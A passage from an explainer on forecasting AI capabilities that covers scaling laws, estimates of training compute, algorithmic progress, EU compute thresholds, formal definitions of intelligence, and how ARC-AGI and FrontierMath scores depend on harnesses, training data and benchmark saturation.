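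Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped. The jumps are the worst case for a forecaster because smaller models' scores show no sign of them. The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one web corpus looked better than models trained on another when loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on programming code.

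Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got more hopeful results by leaving loss out altogether. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula that goes straight from compute to accuracy:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

Here C is training compute, and A and α are specific to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, so two such increases raise accuracy from 50% to 71% and then to 84%. The formula was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a test of school maths problems.

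A factor of 6.7 is only about 14 months of growth in frontier training compute. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't predict when models will first make progress on a task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the range to about 18 times the compute by tracking task-specific signals early in a training run, but that is still less than two years of growth.

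The encouraging and discouraging results are fairly compatible. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes evidence that loss corresponds to capability, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A laboratory planning its next run can hold its data fixed, but someone forecasting the whole industry can't, because laboratories keep changing their data and mostly don't publish it.

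### Estimating the compute of closed models

Leading laboratories rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two methods. If the architecture and the amount of data are public, Epoch AI counts the operations, usually as 6 × parameters × tokens. Otherwise it multiplies chip time by peak chip speed and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 30% to 50%. For example, OpenAI trained its image model ImageGPT for about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

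When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the closed model's scores. This assumes the relationship between compute and scores that a forecaster wants to test, so it overestimates the compute of a model with unusually good algorithms. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute.

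Estimates of training compute have large errors. Epoch AI gives each estimate a 90% range, which is a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates it labels "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. With compute growing 5 times a year, a factor of 31 is just over two years of growth. These errors matter more when comparing two closed models than when fitting a trend through many models, which averages some of the error out.

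It's also unclear what should count as training compute. The usual figures cover the final training run and leave out experiments and abandoned runs. If a laboratory uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, there is no agreed rule on whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much computing capacity the largest developers use for research, training and running models. That is probably a better guide to how much a company can try, but it doesn't show how much compute went into any particular model.

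### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. On that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, as the AI news site Transformer points out in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

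Epoch AI explains the reversal by a change in post-training, the further training done after a model has learned to predict text. Until 2024, post-training took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have the time, the post-training data or the spare compute for experiments.

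On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of about a year of progress at the frontier. Ranking the two by training compute would wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, though the largest training runs were growing fast enough to increase 56-fold over that time. The developers with the largest runs often didn't have the best models.

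Epoch AI expected the old trend to return. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, developers could keep scaling post-training only by scaling the whole budget. If Epoch is right, compute should rank models fairly well between changes of training recipe, though nobody knows in advance when the next change will come.

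### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to correct for changes of recipe:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

Effective compute is a model's training compute times a multiplier for better algorithms. The multiplier is how many times as much compute a reference recipe would need to match the model. If next year's model uses 5 times as many FLOP, and better algorithms make each FLOP as effective as 3 of this year's, it has 15 times the effective compute. After two years of growth at that rate, effective compute is 225 times as large.

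A forecaster can then set the threshold in effective compute as well. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* did this for transformative AI by estimating the effective compute needed to train a model that emulates high-quality human reasoning. The estimate is a soft upper bound, since other ways to automate reasoning may take less compute than imitating people.

The date depends heavily on the multiplier. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 times today's effective compute and FLOP keep growing 5 times a year:

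| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 4.3 years |
| 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| 6× | 30× | 2.0 years |
| 50× | 250× | 1.3 years |

Published estimates of the algorithmic gain cover that entire range.

### How fast algorithms improve

The most common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found roughly that rate, with the training compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It gets a factor of about 3 after restricting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the falling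 cost of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both estimates alongside a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can move in opposite directions. For example, using a smaller model trained for longer than is Chinchilla-optimal to reach a given performance takes more compute for training but less for running the model.

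*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. It assumes that models with the same recipe follow a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The value k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training recipe. The paper estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and gets an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Small errors in k change this factor a lot because k is in the exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and 20.

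*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives by far the highest estimate. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that successively set the record for reaching that level with the least training compute. Averaging across levels, with subjective weights, gives a 60-fold fall in the compute needed each year, or a halving every two months. In the comments, the author accepts that the analysis leaves out closed models without good compute estimates. Starting the line from a model that used compute inefficiently, such as Grok, can also make it steeper, but three capability levels without such models still gave a 16- to 26-fold fall a year.

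Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. The first developer to reach that level may have used compute inefficiently, and later developers know the level is achievable and can copy whatever is public. The 60-fold figure is therefore more relevant to forecasts of how soon many other developers will be able to match today's best models. It doesn't belong in a forecast of when the best models will do something new.

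Several of these estimates could be badly off. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the yearly gain is several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues the same from experience in the field, where few purely algorithmic changes in recent years have had a massive effect. If that's right, future "algorithmic" progress depends mostly on how long developers can keep finding or making better training data.

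Some forecasts depend heavily on which estimate of efficiency gains they use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. The model pools four estimates of efficiency gains. Three are between about 2.5 and 3.2 times a year, but the fourth is only 9% a year. Research keeps accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

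### Whether one multiplier exists

The 9% figure comes from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to work out where the historical gains came from. They removed well-known innovations from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an earlier type of network. Together, the changes they tested gave a gain of less than 10 times at small scale, while Ho's group had estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

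Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At 2023 compute levels, the extrapolated efficiency gain is a factor of 352 from switching to transformers and another factor of 3.7 from switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data. The remaining changes bring the total to a factor of 3,360. The two switches account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The gains that don't depend on scale amount to a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9% a year.

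Gundlach and colleagues then consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency multiplier grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers. So a figure like "3 times a year" means little unless it specifies a reference algorithm and a level of compute.

This weakens the case for simply multiplying the fivefold annual growth in compute by the threefold annual gain from algorithms. If the algorithmic gain is partly a result of the growth in compute, a halt in that growth would also remove much of the algorithmic gain, and effective compute would grow less than threefold a year.

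The exact figures are much less certain than the general pattern. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the 2023 values are long extrapolations, and the earlier version of the paper estimated the total gain at 6,930 times. The study ran no experiments on data selection and covers only the period before reasoning models. The catch-up estimates also count against the strongest interpretation of its results, because later models match earlier ones with far less compute. Something besides scale must therefore have improved, most likely the data.

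### Compute at run time

Training compute leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. A reasoning model can write more tokens before it answers, and a user can let it try a problem many times.

Krajewski and colleagues measured how the share of coding problems a model solves changes with the number of attempts, k. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed, and found that −log(share solved) falls roughly as a power of k. For example, if −log(share solved) halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, a model that solves 25% of problems in one attempt solves 50% in ten and 71% in a hundred. The fall was steeper for models trained with more compute, so they gained more from extra attempts.

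This way of counting requires some way to recognise a correct answer, such as a program's tests. If a model writes a hundred research plans, someone still has to pick the good one, and much of the gain may disappear.

Developers can trade training compute against run-time compute to some extent. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce run-time compute by about a factor of ten. Two models with equal training compute can therefore need very different amounts of run-time compute for the same result.

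A model's capability varies with its run-time budget, and a published score measures it at only one budget. Suppose model A solves 40% of tasks with 100,000 tokens per task and 45% with 10 million, while model B solves 30% and 60% with the same budgets. A is better on the small budget and B on the large one. A chart that shows A's first score and B's second mixes the difference between the models with the difference in budgets.

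Testers can separate the two by running every model at the same set of budgets. If a score is still climbing at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Equal token budgets aren't entirely fair, since a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. Equal spending avoids that problem, but the same money buys more work each year as prices fall. A forecast that a model will do some task by 2028 should therefore state how much the attempt may cost.

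### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet security requirements. Compute suits lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

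More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes similar projections to 2028 by modelling the distribution of training compute across each year's releases and counting the models above each threshold.

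Critics object that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and extra compute used at run time doesn't count towards the threshold. Algorithmic progress also allows capable models to be trained with less compute than the threshold. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later.

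Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter. It spares small developers and helps regulators choose which models to examine, and they can then assess capability directly. The Act also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. This reply is convincing for the largest developers, whose training runs are far above 10²⁵ FLOP. It is weaker for developers that catch up later with much less compute, because the filter will miss their models unless the Commission finds them some other way.

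## Formal definitions of intelligence, and ARC-AGI

Parameters and compute measure what goes into a model, so forecasters still have to guess its capabilities. If they had an exact definition of intelligence that applied to both people and machines, they could measure each new model directly and extrapolate the results. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter published such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

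### Universal intelligence

The mathematical version gives each agent a single number:

intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. An environment is a program that takes in each action and returns an observation and a reward. For example, a chess program could return its reply to each move and a reward of 1 for a win. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

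Suppose there are only three environments. Pressing the left button always gives a reward in the first, pressing the right button always does in the second, and the third is a maze. The shortest program for each button environment is 3 bits long, and the shortest for the maze is 10 bits. (Real programs are much longer, but only the differences in length affect the ranking.) One agent always presses left. The other tries both buttons, learns which one gives a reward, and can usually find its way through the maze.

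| Agent | Left pays (weight 1/8) | Right pays (weight 1/8) | Maze (weight 1/1,024) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Learns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.226 |

The learning agent scores higher overall, as it should, because it does well without knowing in advance which environment it is in. It does slightly worse where the left button gives the reward, because it uses some moves to find that out.

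The maze hardly affects the result. It contributes about 0.0007 to the learning agent's total, less than the agent would gain by raising its reward from the left button from 0.9 to 0.91. An environment as complicated as an office job might need a program of at least a thousand bits, which would give it a weight below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Complicated environments outnumber simple ones, which somewhat offsets their low weights. But the weights add up to a finite total, so beyond some level of complexity all the remaining environments together count for very little.

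Legg and Hutter justified the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification, which seems right for forecasting. Occam's razor helps people choose between explanations of the same evidence, but it doesn't follow that simple environments matter most. Someone who wants to know when AI will do an engineer's job cares mostly about complicated environments.

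Nobody can calculate the score, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general and the sum has infinitely many terms. In an earlier paper on the idea, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the measure had a few weaknesses but argued that it expressed the essentials of machine intelligence.

### The choice of reference machine

Even if Kolmogorov complexity could be calculated exactly, the ranking would still depend on the choice of programming language or, more formally, of the reference machine that runs the programs. Universal intelligence uses program length as an exponent in each environment's weight, so a 7-bit difference in length changes the weight by a factor of 128.

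Suppose a different reference machine needs 10 bits instead of 3 to specify the environment where the right button gives the reward. The always-left agent still scores 0.125, but the learning agent's score drops to 0.114, so the ranking reverses even though both agents behave as before.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer could run, however stupid, there is a reference machine under which it scores almost as high as any agent can. On such a machine, the shortest programs describe environments that give high rewards as long as the agent being tested behaves exactly as that agent would, and give no reward ever again after any deviation. They also proved that AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, can score close to the lowest possible if it plans with one reference machine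 and is scored with another.

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes several bad choices of machine. One of them, the "indifference prior", leaves AIXI with no reason to prefer any action. Each program on this machine starts with a string of bits, one for each step, and a 1 swaps the agent's two buttons at that step. The strings are equally long and so have equal weight, which makes the buttons as likely to be swapped as not at every step, whatever happened earlier. The learning agent in the toy case could work out which button gave the reward because the answer stayed the same, but here there is nothing to learn, so all behaviour is equally good. The theorem applies only to agents that care about a fixed number of steps, and it fails if the agent looks beyond the end of the string.

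These machines are contrived, but there is no agreed test of which programming languages are sensible. A defender of the definition could reply that any sensible language would give sensible rankings, but ordinary languages could still disagree about close comparisons, such as those between successive models from the same laboratory.

### Attempts at a computable test

In 1998, before Legg and Hutter published their definition, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed a computable test called the C-test. It asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a variant by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A computer can calculate this variant because the search for the program with the lowest total can stop once no remaining program could have a lower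 one. The method gives each sequence a difficulty before anyone tries to solve it. People did worse on sequences with higher calculated difficulty, and their scores correlated with their results on ordinary reasoning tests.

In 2003 Pritam Sanghi and David Dowe exposed the weakness of this approach by writing a program of under a thousand lines that got roughly average human scores on several IQ tests and could do nothing else. Letter sequences are informative about people because people who are good at them tend to be good at other things too, but that correlation needn't hold for programs.

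Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turned to interactive environments, which were closer to Legg and Hutter's definition. In 2010 they proposed a test that adapts its difficulty to the test-taker and can be stopped at any time. When Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, the two got similar scores, so the test failed to detect an enormous difference in ability.

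Legg and Joel Veness approximated the original formula more directly in 2011. They chose one tiny programming language as the reference machine, generated random programs in it as environments, and averaged each agent's rewards. Several learning algorithms ranked in the expected order, with an approximation of AIXI at the top. This is encouraging, but the ranking applies only to their chosen language, and random programs contain little that resembles real work. None of these tests became a standard way to track AI progress.

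### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce high skill at any task in a system that can't generalise to anything else. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

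generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the training examples don't provide. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before it started, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. The measure divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose systems A and B become equally good at a new card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. A started with priors of 0.1 and needed 0.2 of experience, which gives a ratio of 2. B started with 0.4 and needed 0.8, which gives 0.5. By this measure, A is four times as intelligent as B on this task, although they play equally well.

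Chollet expressed all three quantities in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute his formula exactly either. But he avoided Legg and Hutter's weighting problem by giving up universality. He argued that any measure of intelligence applies to some range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with humans and give it similar built-in knowledge.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Forecasters have a more practical reason for caution, because a system that learned inefficiently from the whole internet but could then do most office jobs would score badly on Chollet's formula and still transform the economy.

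### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published a test alongside the definition, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The test's conditions stand in for the formula's terms. The tasks require only basic notions, such as objects and simple geometry, to keep priors equal. Experience is limited because each task has its own rule and only a handful of examples, and the tasks used for official scores are private.

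The test remained difficult for five years. The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner got about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, despite the enormous growth in training compute between them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76%, or 88% with about 170 times as much computation at run time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, claims that no other benchmark at the time identified the arrival of this kind of reasoning so precisely. A forecast of ARC-AGI-1 scores from training compute would have missed the jump.

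ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses rules that combine several steps. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025, o3 scored about 3%. The winner of that year's competition, which limited computing resources, reached 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that the top entries generally proposed a solution, checked it and refined it in a loop. By July 2026, general-purpose models had passed 90%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for Anthropic's model.

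Some of that rise probably came from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. It also reports that ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers, without saying which colour each number stands for. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data, whether or not Google intended it.

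In Chollet's formula, practice on similar puzzles counts as experience and lowers the ratio. The published score measures only the share of tasks solved, so a system that learns efficiently can get the same 90% as one that has practised on a million similar puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid, 25 of them public and 110 private. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less.

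The scoring measures efficiency directly, by comparing the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% for the level. At five times as many, it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run at about that point. Later levels count for more, and a cap keeps unusually quick solutions from dominating the average. A model could therefore total 30% by solving every game in slightly less than twice the human number of actions, so the total isn't the percentage of games solved.

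ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept it if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%.

The human baseline has also changed. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it was originally the second-best of ten players. The April revision of the paper uses roughly the median among those who completed the level. In the March results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%, but in the revised paper Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. The scores are all close to zero, but the change shows that a scoring rule or test setting can easily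 reorder the models.

Scores then rose quickly. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He notes that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of 2026, meaning the best models would score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% and 99.9%.

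### Why Astra has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize originally gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, reasoning that a truly general system shouldn't need special help with a new task. Its own trials supported this policy. A harness that researchers had built using other public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

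OpenAI instead objected that the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after each move. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn from its past moves and brief notes. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used one-sixth as many output tokens.

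Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers harnesses built for the benchmark unacceptable but general settings available to every customer fair, as long as the settings and costs are clear. The headline comparison is still unsound because Opus 5's 30.2% came from the private games, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from the public ones, which ARC Prize deliberately made easier.

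ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort:

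| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

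Astra gets a near-perfect score at every reasoning setting when it can use its own memory features. With only notes, its score depends heavily on reasoning effort and is lowest at low effort, lower even than with no reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness beats Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

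Astra's two best scores differ by 37 points, more than the 32 points separating Astra from Opus 5 on the official scores. Switching harness partway through a trend can therefore add more apparent progress than a new generation of models did. TNW admits making this mistake in its launch coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from a different harness, Standard.

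The 62.7% figure is better for measuring a trend across developers, because the interface is the same for everyone. It still partly reflects the interface, since any interface suits some models better than others, and OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning that the Standard harness removes. The 99.9% figure is more informative about what customers can get from Astra today.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores show about intelligence

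By the test's measure, Astra learns the games more efficiently than people. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that models that could finish the games would still need far more exploration than people. It found that frontier models generally play at about human efficiency once they have worked out a game's rules.

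Chollet and his colleagues chose to measure efficiency by counting moves and ignoring the thinking between them. This lets them compare people and machines, but it leaves out the cost of the thinking. Astra's best runs cost about $340 to $470 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost roughly 20 to 40 times as much as a person.

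Practice could also explain some of the rise, as it probably did on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's result with its result on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by a much smaller margin and roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI also released Astra after the format was public,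 so the same doubt applies to its score.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people will look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says it isn't claiming that the model is AGI. It notes that the benchmark's games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world, and that it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI.

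ARC Prize's position is consistent, but it limits what the tests can establish. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A low score on easy games is good evidence that a system lacks this ability, but a high score shows only that the system can learn this kind of game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same concern, that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle.

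The ARC-AGI series is also poorly suited to long forecasts. ARC Prize designs each version around what current models can't do, so scores start near zero whatever the general level of AI. Scores rose from 3% to over 90% in 14 months on ARC-AGI-2, and from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months on ARC-AGI-3, though the harness changed during the latter period. No common scale connects the versions, so the faster rise on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't by itself show that progress sped up.

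### A battery of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a broader approach, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It divides cognition into ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each area is worth up to 10 points, for a total of 100.

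GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, because it couldn't keep learning from experience after training.

Nothing in the theory implies that the ten areas are equally important. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine areas shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44 with no change in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity and to prioritize breadth. That is reasonable for a summary, but it doesn't help a forecaster interpret a total of 80.

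Weights matter less when psychologists test people, because someone who does well in one area tends to do well in the others, so most weightings rank people similarly. AI systems can have far more uneven profiles. Adding up the scores also lets strength in one area make up for having no ability in another. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90, yet it couldn't learn a new job over several months as an employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at the whole profile. The total rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero.

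## Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tracking of AI progress relies on benchmarks rather than a definition of intelligence. These benchmarks cover tasks from school arithmetic to repairing software. Forecasting by plotting one benchmark's scores over time rarely works for long.

### Floors and ceilings

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, but by June GPT-5.5 had scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, about 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model had saturated the tier. The software company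 Vellum gives the score in OpenAI's results as 97.6%.

Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can compare models only while they are in the middle of its range. A model that can almost solve the problems scores 0%, the same as one that can't understand them, and a model that is just good enough to solve them all scores 100%, the same as one that could solve much harder problems. Tier 4, for example, can record at most 2.4 points of further progress.

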